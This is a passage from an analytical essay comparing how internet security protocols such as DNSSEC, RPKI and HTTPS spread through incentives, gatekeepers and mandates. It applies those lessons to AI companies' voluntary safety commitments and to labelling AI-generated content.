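The first three rows are the best evidence for private gain in the history of DNSSEC. Large operators signed far more than small ones only where a registry paid them. Their size and expertise alone made no visible difference in .com.

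The last two rows concern upkeep. The US standards agency, NIST, advises operators to replace short signing keys every 90 days, because an attacker has more time to break a key that stays in use. Most large operators used short keys. Over 90% of the domains that failed the test never changed their keys during the period. Changing keys is complicated, a mistake can take a domain offline, and neither registry required it for the discount. Large operators did about as well as small ones, or somewhat worse, on the choice of algorithm and key length, which an operator sets once.

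An old key still exposes ordinary forgeries, so these domains had real protection, though less than they should have had. Outside the discount schemes, the same operators had also signed many .com, .net and .org domains, probably because they used one system for everything. For about half of these, they had never filed the fingerprint that completes the chain of signatures, so the signing was useless. Van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues suggest that the operators didn't bother because nobody was paying for that step.

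Financial incentives improved the practices that the registries measured. The Swedish registry paid for correct answers to queries, the Dutch registry deducted money for signing errors, and errors became rare. Neither registry measured whether operators changed their keys, and most large operators did not change them.

### Protection against forged paths

Signing a route's origin protects the address holder only against false origins, and attackers can choose another method. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructed one campaign that used both false origins and another method. Between 10 June and 7 July 2026, two networks falsely announced 13 blocks of 256 addresses each that belonged to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. Most announcements lasted only minutes. None of the blocks had a signed record, so route checking had nothing to compare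 the announcements with.

On 19 July the method changed, and one of the two networks, AS402425, began to appear in the middle of paths that ended at the real Chinese carriers. One path read 852, 41095, 402425, 4837. The last number belongs to China Unicom, which does hold the addresses, so a route check would have given the same result as for a genuine route. The false part was the claim that China Unicom's traffic went through AS402425. The first forged paths covered six large blocks with about 1.44 million addresses, and on 1 August the number of affected blocks reached 1,294. The activity stopped after 14 October.

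BGPKIT itself missed this second phase at first because it searched only for false origins, and it dated the end of the campaign to 7 July. The carriers have since signed records that make 12 of the 13 original announcements Invalid, but those records would not protect against the forged paths. The blocks the attackers started with were unsigned, so something other than signing may have prompted them to change methods.

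ASPA records, which list a network's real upstream providers, address this gap. If China Unicom had published one, AS402425 would not have been on it. A network that checked such records would then have rejected the path from a customer or peer, but not necessarily from a provider. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,139 records from 4,136 networks on 16 November 2026, out of tens of thousands of networks. About 90 were new that week. Path protection is far behind origin signing, but the number of networks with a record has grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, when it was 556.

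ASPA's late start explains much of the gap, since the rules for checking its records are still a draft. Publishing a record, like signing routes, takes little effort and protects the publisher's own routes, so ASPA's fast growth is what we would expect if private gain drives adoption. BGPsec, which offers little benefit until nearly everyone adopts it, has no users.

Each publisher's protection also depends on what other networks publish, which the count doesn't show. Of the 15 networks that ASPA publishers most often name as their provider, nine have published nothing themselves, including Hurricane Electric, which 621 publishers name, and Lumen, which 229 name. The publishers that name these nine have protected the link to their provider but not the link above it. Zhang also found 53 records from networks that appeared in no route at all, so those records add to the total but currently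 protect nothing.

### Which AI promises did companies keep?

AI developers' promises also differ in how much they benefit the company that keeps them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, 15 of which signed in 2023 and the last, Apple, in July 2024. They turned the text of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They accepted only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and judged each company mainly by its flagship model. Two researchers scored each question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

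The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
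| Attack their own models to find faults | 35% |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The highest and lowest averages are both misleading. The highest is for marking content, where Wang and colleagues gave full scores to companies that make no sound or images. The eight that do averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. The lowest is for protecting model weights, where the study's abstract gives 17% instead of 23%. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because it has a full score in the study's table but is listed in the introduction among the eleven companies with zero.

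We can't tell from the scores for protecting model weights which companies kept that promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and a company that said nothing scored zero however well it guarded its models. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. The low score therefore doesn't contradict the private-gain theory, which predicts that this promise should be among the best kept because developers have an obvious interest in keeping rivals from stealing models that were expensive to train. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three requirements in public, so others could probably disclose more than they do.

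Rewards for outsiders who find faults are easier to judge, because a reward scheme can't work unless people know about it. Eight companies scored no points for having one. A scheme helps a company find faults before criminals do, but it also pays strangers to uncover embarrassing ones. Half of the signatories apparently either didn't think a scheme was worthwhile or left AI out of the ones they had.

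The promise to publish reports gives the clearest test, because a company cannot keep it in secret. Secrecy could explain a missing result only where publishing it would be dangerous. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such descriptions are also advertising. Fifteen listed forbidden or unsuitable uses, which can help protect a company from blame. Twelve described their models' limitations. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published the results of attacks on their own models. The companies were much more likely to publish what helped sell a product than what might put customers off.

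Participation in information sharing was also widest where it required only membership, as with MANRS. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members have more staff for this work and more to gain from a reputation for safety. The commitments also suit them better, since the White House wrote the commitments with leading developers in mind.

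The method is biased in favour of the private-gain theory, because a company is more likely to publicize a kept promise when doing so improves its image. If companies kept all their promises equally well but advertised only the flattering ones, the scores would still favour promises that serve the company. The comparison within public reporting mostly avoids this problem, but comparisons between different promises do not.

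The yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how well a company kept a commitment, just as a count of signed domains doesn't show which ones never change their keys. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly if they had never signed. The White House text contains no promise to withhold a dangerous model, so none of the 30 questions covers a promise that would have kept a company's best product off the market.

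## Can large players bring the rest along?

A practice that brings its adopters little benefit may still spread if a company they depend on insists on it. The largest transit networks, an internet exchange in Indonesia, the Chrome browser and the authorities that issue web certificates have all applied this kind of pressure without a law requiring it. Their results vary widely, partly because it is much easier to protect other people's traffic than to get them to change their own practices.

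### The largest transit networks start checking

On 11 February 2019 AT&T stopped accepting Invalid routes from its peers. It still accepted them from its customers, but was warning those customers that fewer and fewer networks would do so (Borkenhagen 2019, *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers*). Telia Carrier began rejecting Invalid routes on all its connections on 4 February 2020, according to its *TC Route filtering with RPKI*.

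Later that month someone on a European mailing list remarked that nobody really used RPKI. Randy Bush answered with a list of networks that did, which included AT&T, Cogent, Tata, Telia and PCCW, the company that had relayed the YouTube hijack. Job Snijders (2020) replied that NTT would join them in 30 days, and it did. NTT could not run the check on one connection to a large peer for technical reasons. Snijders (2020), in *NTT/AS2914 enabled RPKI OV 'invalid = reject' EBGP policies*, pointed out that blocking a hijack on 29 of 30 connections was little use if it came in through the last one. The peer solved the problem by filtering its own announcements before sending them to NTT.

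Lumen followed in March 2021. That April, Zayo and Deutsche Telekom each passed on more than 2,000 Invalid routes, the most in a rough ranking of networks in *Cogent RPKI invalid filtering* (2021). Deutsche Telekom began checking routes on 22 February 2024, according to its *Enhancement of Global Internet Security*. Zayo began checking routes from its peers in 2022 and from its customers in April 2024. After that, Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, counted only one holdout among the networks large enough not to pay for transit.

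Nearly all of the largest networks adopted within about five years, probably because each adopter made the next one's decision safer. In the simulation by Gill and colleagues, networks adopted to take traffic from rivals, but the real networks don't mention this motive in their announcements. An NTT engineer wrote in *Networks enforcing RPKI validation* (2019) that AT&T's move had "definitely lowered the barrier to deployment for others". The first large network to reject a route with a faulty record may cut its customers off from a legitimate site. By the time the tenth does so, the site's owner has probably noticed the fault, or the site is already hard to reach.

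Money influenced the order in which AT&T and Zayo acted. Both started with peers, which paid them nothing, and left paying customers until later. Madory notes that Zayo's first step had little effect because nearly all of its big peers were already rejecting the same routes.

### How far an Invalid route travels

IPinfo measured the result on 28 September 2026 for 1.6 million address blocks, using several hundred routers that share their routes with public archives. A typical Valid route reached 596 of these routers, a typical unsigned route reached 595, and a typical Invalid route reached two. When the wrong network had announced the addresses, as in a hijack, 71% of the routes reached only one router.

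These figures probably overstate the effect of checking, because many Invalid routes are internal announcements that leak out by accident, and some would not have spread far anyway. When Madory excluded routes seen by fewer than ten vantage points for this reason, the drop over time was much smaller, from an average of 82.5 vantage points at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024. However, most of the largest networks were already checking by 2022. Kentik's *How much does RPKI ROV reduce the propagation of invalid routes?* estimated that year that an Invalid result cut a route's spread by a half to two thirds.

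An attack on Orange España in January 2024 gives cleaner evidence, because the routes stayed the same and only the signed records changed. A hacker logged in to the company's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and altered its records so that many of its genuine routes became Invalid. Madory found that the reach of one of these routes fell below 20%. Rejecting Invalid routes stops hijacks, but it can also knock a legitimate network offline if someone tampers with its records.

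A year earlier, Pakistan's national telecoms company had repeated its 2008 mistake and announced a false route, this time for part of an address block that Orange in France held and had signed. *Exploring the Latest RPKI ROV Adoption Numbers* (Madory and Snijders, 2023) reports that only 25% of Kentik's sources received the false route, and that this could have fallen to about 1% if one more large network had rejected it.

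### Why so few networks need to check

Most networks still don't check. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between several hundred and just over three thousand of 77,600 networks do. The 27% figure in *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* is higher partly because that study could classify only about 2,400 networks.

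Protection can be strong even when few networks check routes, because a false route usually has to cross a large transit network to get far. Suppose a thousand small networks all buy service from one large provider and have no other connections. If the provider starts rejecting Invalid routes, all of them gain protection, even though only one of the 1,001 networks checks routes.

A provider's checks leave gaps because real networks have other connections. Chen and colleagues describe a network, A, whose provider, B, rejects a false route. A never receives that route, so its operators believe their traffic is safe. But B sends the traffic through a third network, C, which does not check routes and passes it to the hijacker. Chen and colleagues modelled such attacks across the whole internet and estimated a 14.1% success rate. Without any checking, the traffic could still reach the hijacker,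 but A's operators would have a better chance of noticing.

Large networks also make exceptions. Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces more than 96% of Invalid blocks to explainable misconfigurations, so a network that rejects them all mostly rejects honest mistakes. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, traced traffic to blocks with Invalid routes under IPv6, the newer address system. Fewer than 10% of the traces led only to the Invalid origin when another usable route existed, compared with about a quarter when none did. Blocks whose Invalid status had an ordinary operational explanation remained much more widely reachable than the rest, which suggests that some networks tolerate a bad record to keep a legitimate customer connected.

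The large networks put almost no pressure on anyone to sign, because an unsigned route travels as far as a signed one. They made signing more useful, since a signature now keeps a false route from spreading. Even so, Madory described the growth in signing as remarkably steady over the four years to 2024, with no sign of a surge as one large network after another began checking routes. Growth jumped in 2026, but largely because of China, whose address registry has ties to the state.

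### Indonesia

In Indonesia, a gatekeeper seems at first to have persuaded networks to sign their routes. The country's association of internet providers runs both the address registry, IDNIC, and a large internet exchange, IIX, where 791 networks connect. Members can send their routes to the exchange's route server, which passes them on to the other members. Since 2023 the server has dropped Invalid routes. APNIC (2026) calls this a major "forcing function" behind the rise in signing, from under 1% of routes to over 90% in five years.

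APNIC's *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025) reported an even more striking rise, from 66% to 90.55% in about three months of 2025. The registry's own figures rule this out. Lumintarjo (2026), in *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table*, gives this series:

| Date | Indonesian routes with a valid record |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | 1% |
| August 2021 | 64% |
| July 2023 | 77% |
| February 2024 | 80% |
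| February 2025 | 86% |
| February 2026 | 90% |

Arif (2025), in *IDNIC-APJII Update*, gives a slightly lower figure of 83% for early 2025 but also dates the 66% figure to 2021. The sudden jump was probably an error in the data.

The main surge came in the nine months to August 2021, well before the exchange began dropping routes. The registry had just started letting members create records through its website and was campaigning for them to do so. It ran workshops, emailed members whose routes were unsigned, and added a button that fixed a missing or faulty record. In the slides, Lumintarjo appears to credit direct contact with members for 3,641 new records, more than 90% of the campaign's total.

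Coverage grew unremarkably after the exchange began enforcing its policy. IDNIC (2023) aimed for 90% that year but didn't reach it until 2026. From mid-2023 to February 2026, coverage rose by 13 points in Indonesia and by about 17 worldwide, though the worldwide figure started much lower. The exchange's members have records for 88% of their routes, which is no better than the country as a whole.

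This isn't surprising, because the exchange accepts unsigned routes "for now", so members had to correct wrong records but lost nothing by having none. The policy may have helped in other ways, for instance by making the campaign's warnings more believable, but the timing suggests that the registry's help and persistence deserve most of the credit.

The exchange also did little for checking elsewhere in the country, where only about 22% of test locations are protected. Its server cannot filter routes that members exchange directly with each other or receive from abroad. *Keep Your Friends Close* found the same weakness at five large exchanges, where direct connections carried 3.4 times as many paths on average as connections through the route server. It then mapped 2,156 networks and removed every link that checking would close to a false route, which broke the map into 808 separate pieces.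 When it removed only the links through exchanges' route servers, 2,110 of the networks stayed connected, so a false route could still reach nearly all of them.

### How the web moved to HTTPS

HTTPS is the web's basic protocol with TLS added. To offer it, a site needs a certificate confirming that it controls its domain. Certificates used to cost money and take effort to install, and most sites did without. Within about five years the majority of web traffic had switched:

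| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search ranking starts to favour HTTPS sites slightly |
| September 2015 | Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, issues its first free certificate |
| January 2017 | Chrome labels unencrypted pages that ask for passwords "Not Secure" |
| July 2018 | Chrome puts the label on every unencrypted page |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks permission before opening any unencrypted public site |

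The dates for search and for the two labels come from an essay by TinyFish, a technology company. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of pages opened in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, reports a smaller rise in Firefox data, from below 30% to around 80% worldwide. Its director, Aas (2025), puts the starting point at 39% in *A Note from our Executive Director*. By any of these measures, encryption spread faster than route signing or DNSSEC has worldwide, although route signing has grown even faster in individual countries such as Indonesia.

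The causes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The search bonus was weak and affected fewer than 1% of queries. Free certificates were clearly important, because Let's Encrypt had issued 100 million by June 2017, a year before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page. Let's Encrypt's software also renewed certificates automatically, and hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify could switch on encryption for all their customers at once. As with DNSSEC checking at KPN, a few decisions covered millions of people without their having to decide anything themselves.

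Chrome then penalized sites for not adopting encryption, which neither the transit networks nor the Indonesian exchange had done. It could do so because a browser can tell with certainty whether a connection is encrypted and can show a warning to the site's own visitors. Chrome had about 54% of the browser market, so one company's update reached most of a site's audience.

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced Chrome's last and harshest penalty for unencrypted sites, the change of October 2026, when only a few percent of page visits were still unencrypted. In Google's trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week. Chrome does not keep repeating the warning for sites that a user visits regularly, but the same rule would still have produced far more warnings in 2015, when more than half of page visits were unencrypted,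 and users might well have switched browsers. A gatekeeper risks little by threatening a penalty once most of the market has complied, so somebody else may have to get adoption started. For HTTPS, Let's Encrypt did much of that work with money from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust.

Progress stalled after 2020 despite the "Not Secure" label. Most of the remaining unencrypted traffic went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, which authorities can't easily issue certificates for. But Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and learned that, for many, switching "simply has not received attention". Holders of easily signed address blocks seem to have neglected RPKI for a similar reason.

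Chrome's power has kept growing. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use ECDSA P-256, a common type of key. Sites that depend on those authorities have just over three months to replace their certificates or lose visitors to a full-page warning. Google is making the change to prepare for future attacks on encryption, but it alone made the decision and set the deadline.

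### Why nobody did the same for DNSSEC

No browser warns users when a site's domain is unsigned. Qrator Labs' *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) notes that there is no padlock icon for signed domains either, so users can't tell them from unsigned ones. The resolver checks the signature, but it can't show users a warning. It can only return the address or refuse to, and a resolver that refused unsigned domains would cut its users off from about 93% of all domains. Browser makers also had less reason to act, because TLS already protected their users against most fake sites.

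DNSSEC has no equivalent of the free, automatic certificate either. A site can install a certificate without help from its competitors or its registry, but a signed domain needs the registry, the registrar, the DNS operator and the resolver to work together. Mistakes can make a domain unreachable and are sometimes slow to undo. When Slack tried to sign slack.com, a fault in Amazon's signing software made the domain fail for users whose resolvers checked signatures. Slack withdrew the fingerprint of its signing key, but resolvers could keep the old copy for 24 hours, so the company had to ask Google, Cloudflare and internet providers to clear it.

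Signing mistakes do more damage when more resolvers check signatures. In New Zealand, where 84% of users have resolvers that check, a signing error at the national registry broke names across the whole .nz domain. Widespread checking therefore makes signing more useful to a domain holder but also riskier.

Some pressure has come through certificate authorities since 15 March 2026. Before issuing a certificate, an authority looks up the domain to confirm that the applicant controls it and to check whether its holder has restricted who may issue certificates for it. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, now requires authorities to check any DNSSEC signatures the domain has during these lookups. Apple proposed the rule, Chrome's representative endorsed it, and no member voted against it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2*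 (2025).

The rule does not require anyone to sign a domain, and unsigned domains get certificates as before. The ballot's title suggested otherwise. When a participant objected in *Discussion Period Begins* (2025), Henry Birge-Lee, who had worked on the proposal, confirmed that it covered only domains already using DNSSEC.

Under the rule, a domain's signature now helps prevent the kind of fraudulent certificate that Huston described, which TLS alone could not do. But Certera's *DNSSEC Validation for SSL Certificates* warns that certificate authorities will refuse certificates to domains with faulty signatures, so an error can now cause trouble even for visitors whose resolvers don't check signatures. Cebeci (2025), in *Certificate Authorities to validate DNSSEC by mid-March 2026*, expects no extra work for holders whose signatures are already correct. Overall, the rule probably makes signing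 somewhat more attractive to careful operators and less attractive to everyone else.

Browser makers could go further. Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA extensions to become mandatory* describes how Chrome required certificate authorities to support another protection in February 2026, three months before the forum voted on it. But requiring every site to sign its domain would leave most of the web without certificates. DNSSEC adoption is roughly where HTTPS adoption was before free certificates, so penalizing sites that lack it would be too disruptive for a browser maker to risk.

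### Possible gatekeepers in AI

To apply Chrome's method to AI, a company would have to be hard for developers to avoid, able to see when a safety practice is missing, and willing to upset its own customers. Several kinds of company meet some of these conditions.

Cloud companies come closest to the transit networks in reach. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power and sell access to many developers' models. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would be policing a partner or a partner's rival. Google and Microsoft also build their own models. A host that refused a popular model because it lacked safety tests would lose the fees to another host. The transit networks enforced security protocols on their paying customers last, and cloud companies have more to lose from enforcing safety commitments on theirs.

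Large buyers can use their purchasing power to spread conditions on AI, but those conditions won't necessarily make it safer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, contracts would charge a supplier for removing its model if the agency ended the deal over a violation. Sherman wanted a similar mechanism for routing security, but this order reflected the buyer's priorities and included nothing on weapons, cyberattacks or the theft of model weights.

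Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm, because they pay for it. They could offer cover only to businesses whose AI suppliers had passed certain tests. However, an insurer that cannot estimate a risk may prefer not to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business without cover may choose its AI supplier more carefully, but developers can't learn from an exclusion what they would have to do to be insurable.

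Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, which would hurt a developer that sells mainly to consumers. They have much less influence over a model that businesses reach through the web or an API. Leading developers can set terms for the businesses that build on their models, but those terms don't bind rival developers. If a model's weights are free to download, anyone can run it without going through a host or a store, much as members of an internet exchange can bypass its filter by connecting directly to each other.

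A gatekeeper could start with labels, which are milder than exclusion. A cloud company's catalogue could state beside each model whether its developer had published safety tests, much as Chrome labelled unencrypted pages for years before it interrupted anyone. The company could easily check whether a report existed, and it would lose few sales. Somebody would also have to make testing cheap for small developers, as Let's Encrypt did with certificates. But the label would show only whether a report existed, and that report could be thorough or nearly worthless, whereas Chrome's "Not Secure" label described a fact about the connection that the browser had verified.

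### Labels for AI-made content

Marking AI-generated content is the AI practice with the clearest network effect. Like the internet protocols, it requires action on two sides, because a generator has to mark what it makes and a website or app has to read the mark and show it to people. Two methods are widely used. C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it, attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. SynthID, from Google, hides a pattern in the image, sound or text itself that software can detect later.

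As with Bob's unsigned email, the benefit of marking depends on what people can conclude from an unmarked image. Suppose that 40 of every 100 images online are AI-made. If generators mark half of them, 80 images are unmarked and 20 of those are AI-made, so an unmarked image still has a 25% chance of being AI-made. If generators mark nine tenths, only 4 of the 64 unmarked images are AI-made, or about 6%. These figures overstate the benefit, because people who want to deceive will choose a generator that leaves no mark or will remove the mark afterwards. For images that somebody has a reason to fake, a missing mark is therefore much weaker evidence that the image is real.

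Large companies have readily adopted the marking half. By the end of 2024, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sat on the C2PA coalition's steering committee. Google reported in May 2025 that it had put SynthID on more than 10 billion pieces of content. Marking was also the best-kept of the White House promises in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Adoption has gone worse among the platforms that are meant to read C2PA records. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with a C2PA record attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and only in a description they had to open. Several of the platforms' owners had publicly supported the standard.

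Social platforms are well placed to spread the use of these labels, since nearly all widely shared images pass through a few of them. They could show every mark they find, and later add a notice to images that have no record of their origin, as Chrome did with unencrypted pages. But platforms earn money when people watch and share, and a prominent label may discourage both. Some platforms also offer their own AI generators and want people to enjoy the results. Google had little to lose when Chrome labeled other companies' websites "Not Secure", whereas a social platform would be putting the warning on its own product.

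## What did mandates change, and when were they needed?

A government can require a security practice even when no company would profit from enforcing it. Few governments have done so for routing or naming, and the requirements that took effect mostly applied to public bodies. It is still useful to compare public bodies with private networks that had no such requirement, and to compare two protocols within the same public bodies when only one was mandatory.

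### Federal domains and federal routes

In July 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a practical way to plant forged addresses in resolvers. The next month the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to sign their domains with DNSSEC. It gave the .gov registry until January 2009 and the agencies until December 2009.

Network World, a trade publication, reported in January 2010 that about 80% of federal websites had missed the deadline, and in 2012 that about 40% still had not complied. By 2017, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found DNSSEC on about 90% of popular federal sites, while only 0.8% of .com domains had signatures that year. The order made a very large difference, but adoption took about eight years instead of the sixteen months it allowed.

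No similar order required agencies to sign their routes, and hardly any did. *The US Makes a Big Step Toward Better Routing Security* (Polk, 2024) reports that other networks could verify only about 1% of US government routes until May 2024, when several Commerce Department agencies began signing theirs. Private American networks had reached about 36% by then.

This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as the history of these protocols offers, because the same agencies, none of which had competitors, faced both protocols, and only DNSSEC was compulsory. It is imperfect, since DNSSEC had a head start of several years and ARIN's terms for holders of old addresses may have discouraged some agencies from adopting RPKI. But private networks dealt with the same registry and signed far more.

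The Internet Society opposed routing rules for private networks, but Polk, who works there, wants the government to require secure routing in its contracts with network suppliers. Some opponents of regulation therefore accept some requirements when the government is the customer.

### The Dutch comply-or-explain rule

The Netherlands tried a softer duty. From 2012 public bodies had to adopt DNSSEC unless they had a very good reason not to, while private companies were outside the rule. Bakker (2018), in *Policy instruments and the adoption of DNSSEC*, compares the sectors using surveys by SIDN:

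| Group | Covered by the rule? | Domains signed earlier | Domains signed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and semi-public bodies | Yes | 11% (2014) | 59% |
| Municipalities alone | Yes | Almost none (2014) | 63% |
| Telecoms companies | No | No figure | 33% |
| Internet providers | No | No figure | 22% |
| All .nl domains | Mostly no | About 25% (end of 2012) | 49% |

The rule looks more effective when judged by the change over time than by the 2017 figures alone. Public bodies gained 48 points in three years, while all Dutch domains gained about 24 in almost five, even though registrars were earning a discount for signing. In 2017, public bodies were only ten points ahead of Dutch domains in general.

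In 2014 public bodies were well behind everyone else, although the rule already applied to them. Bakker credits their later progress to organizations making system architects and purchasing departments responsible for the rule and including it in audits. The office that registers domains for the central government went further and enforced the rule by switching off email on each new domain until it met every required email standard.

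The low figures for companies outside the rule are weaker evidence. They measure whether a provider had signed its own company domain, which matters less than whether a town hall has signed the domain where residents file their forms. Bakker also notes that providers saw few attacks on domain names and that some would have had to adapt their software, so accepting the risk was economically rational for them. A mandate might have raised the figures without making many people safer.

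The Dutch cabinet still thought public bodies were moving too slowly, so it drafted a law that would let a minister make such standards compulsory without going back to parliament. Bakker's main criticism was that the draft ignored checking, which was still uncommon in the Netherlands. Bakker expected access providers to need state help and recommended co-regulation, in which government and industry would share the work and possibly the cost. Yet KPN later turned on checking without any legal duty. The mandate had covered only the other half of DNSSEC, which registrars were already being paid to supply.

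### China's signing campaign of 2026

Signing spread fastest in China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that signed records covered 4% of the country's routes in April 2026 and 81% by July. IPinfo, which counted addresses instead of routes, found that the signed share rose from 3.7% to 83.0% in the year to September, accounting for almost 60% of the worldwide increase. In the rest of the world, the share rose from 58.0% to 63.2%, slightly less than it had risen the year before.

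Very few organizations made this happen. CNNIC, the national address registry, published the records for the main carriers. Each entry in these records pairs a block of addresses with a network that may announce it. Kentik counted 2,336 entries on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July. Ten networks, mostly belonging to China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, received more than half of the new entries. A single record for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

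Since the three carriers are state-owned and CNNIC answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, it would be natural to assume that the government had ordered them to sign. The published documents don't show such an order, and the dates are wrong for the most obvious candidate:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | CNNIC and the main carriers publish a guide to deploying RPKI |
| December 2025 | Only 2.9% of Chinese routes are Valid |
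| April 2026 | The rapid increase in signing begins |
| May 2026 | Valid routes begin to carry most of the China-bound traffic in Kentik's data |
| 1 July 2026 | Four government bodies adopt a guideline on internet resources |
| 13 July 2026 | They publish it |
| 20 July 2026 | CNNIC's records contain 95,535 entries |

The campaign was already three months old when the guideline was adopted, going by the adoption date in Global Trade Alert's *Guidelines on promoting the high-quality development of internet fundamental resources* (2026). The guideline's wording doesn't fit an order to sign either. The Chinese text, *关于推动互联网基础资源高质量发展的指导意见* (2026), mentions RPKI once, in a list of research goals, where it calls for breakthroughs in the key technologies for large-scale deployment. It also calls for better route verification and more complete rules on addresses, names and routing, so a legal duty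 may come later. Tang (2026), in *Driving High-quality Development of Internet Fundamental Resources*, likewise lists RPKI among technical bottlenecks. USITO's *MIIT, CAC, NDRC, and NDA Jointly Release Guiding Opinions*, a summary from a trade group for American technology companies, describes the document mainly as a roadmap showing companies where to expect government support and attention.

The earlier guide, CNNIC's *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025), comes closer to an instruction. Written with China Mobile and the research institutes of the other two carriers, it says that address holders must sign every block they announce. It describes routing security as a matter of network sovereignty and national security, and warns that networks without RPKI could become harder to reach from abroad. But it is a technical manual and carries no penalties, and it says only that networks "may choose"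 to check routes.

CNNIC prepared in much the same way as Indonesia's registry had. It held a forum on routing security, ran a test across several networks, and trained more than 400 people in 2025, some in courses that also covered IPv6 (Yu, 2026, *CNNIC Update*). The hijacks that hit Chinese carriers in 2026 can't have prompted the campaign, because the first came in June.

This is best described as central direction. No known law or published order required the carriers to sign, though the government may have privately told them to. China is therefore poor evidence for legal mandates. It is better evidence that signing is easy once someone with authority over the large networks decides it should happen, since the technology did not change between December and April.

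The contrast with South Korea shows how much depends on that authority. In March 2026 APNIC Blog expected coverage to improve in China and South Korea because both national registries had made commitments on routing security. By the summer China had signed most of its routes, while South Korea, whose carriers are private rivals, had still signed almost none. Only a few months had passed, so South Korea may yet catch up. Coverage has also jumped suddenly in other countries. IPinfo found that it rose in a year from 23% to 99% of addresses in Egypt and from 37% to 78% in Mexico, but did not investigate why.

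Rapid adoption also risks outages. According to Kentik, North Korea once took its whole internet offline by making a mistake when signing just four address blocks. CNNIC withdrew 486 entries and reissued another 798 during its campaign, but Kentik reported no comparable outage.

### The FCC's proposal for routing plans

The United States came closest to a routing mandate for private companies in June 2024, when the FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) proposed that every broadband provider write a plan and update it every year. The plan would describe what the provider had done and would do next to sign its routes, and how thoroughly it checked the routes it received from peers and customers.

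Nine large companies, including AT&T, Comcast, Lumen and Verizon, would file their plans confidentially and send the FCC further data every quarter. The FCC suggested that a corporate officer vouch for each filing. Smaller providers would have to show their plans to FCC staff only on request.

The FCC declined to set any common requirements or deadlines. A provider could have complied by reporting honestly that it had signed very little and had modest plans to sign more. The agency argued that requiring plans would make companies consider the benefits of signing and checking, and that regular reports would let it judge whether their efforts were reasonable. It pointed out that only 38% of US networks had signed records in May 2024, that results varied widely between providers, and that checking was limited or incomplete.

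The proposed annual reports to a regulator could have increased signing, because many holders of unsigned blocks seem simply to have neglected them. Lumen, which had signed almost nothing, would have had to explain that every year. But the proposal would have done much less to increase checking, because networks have real reasons not to check and could simply have described those reasons in their reports.

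The proposal has not become a rule, so nobody knows whether the plans would have worked. It rested mainly on Title II of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC regulate telephone companies, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband is not covered by it. The FCC would now need different legal authority, and its current leadership has shown no sign of looking for it.

### The ruling on carrier security

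The FCC did withdraw a different measure, a ruling unrelated to signing or checking routes. In 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC issued the ruling, which held that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to secure their networks.

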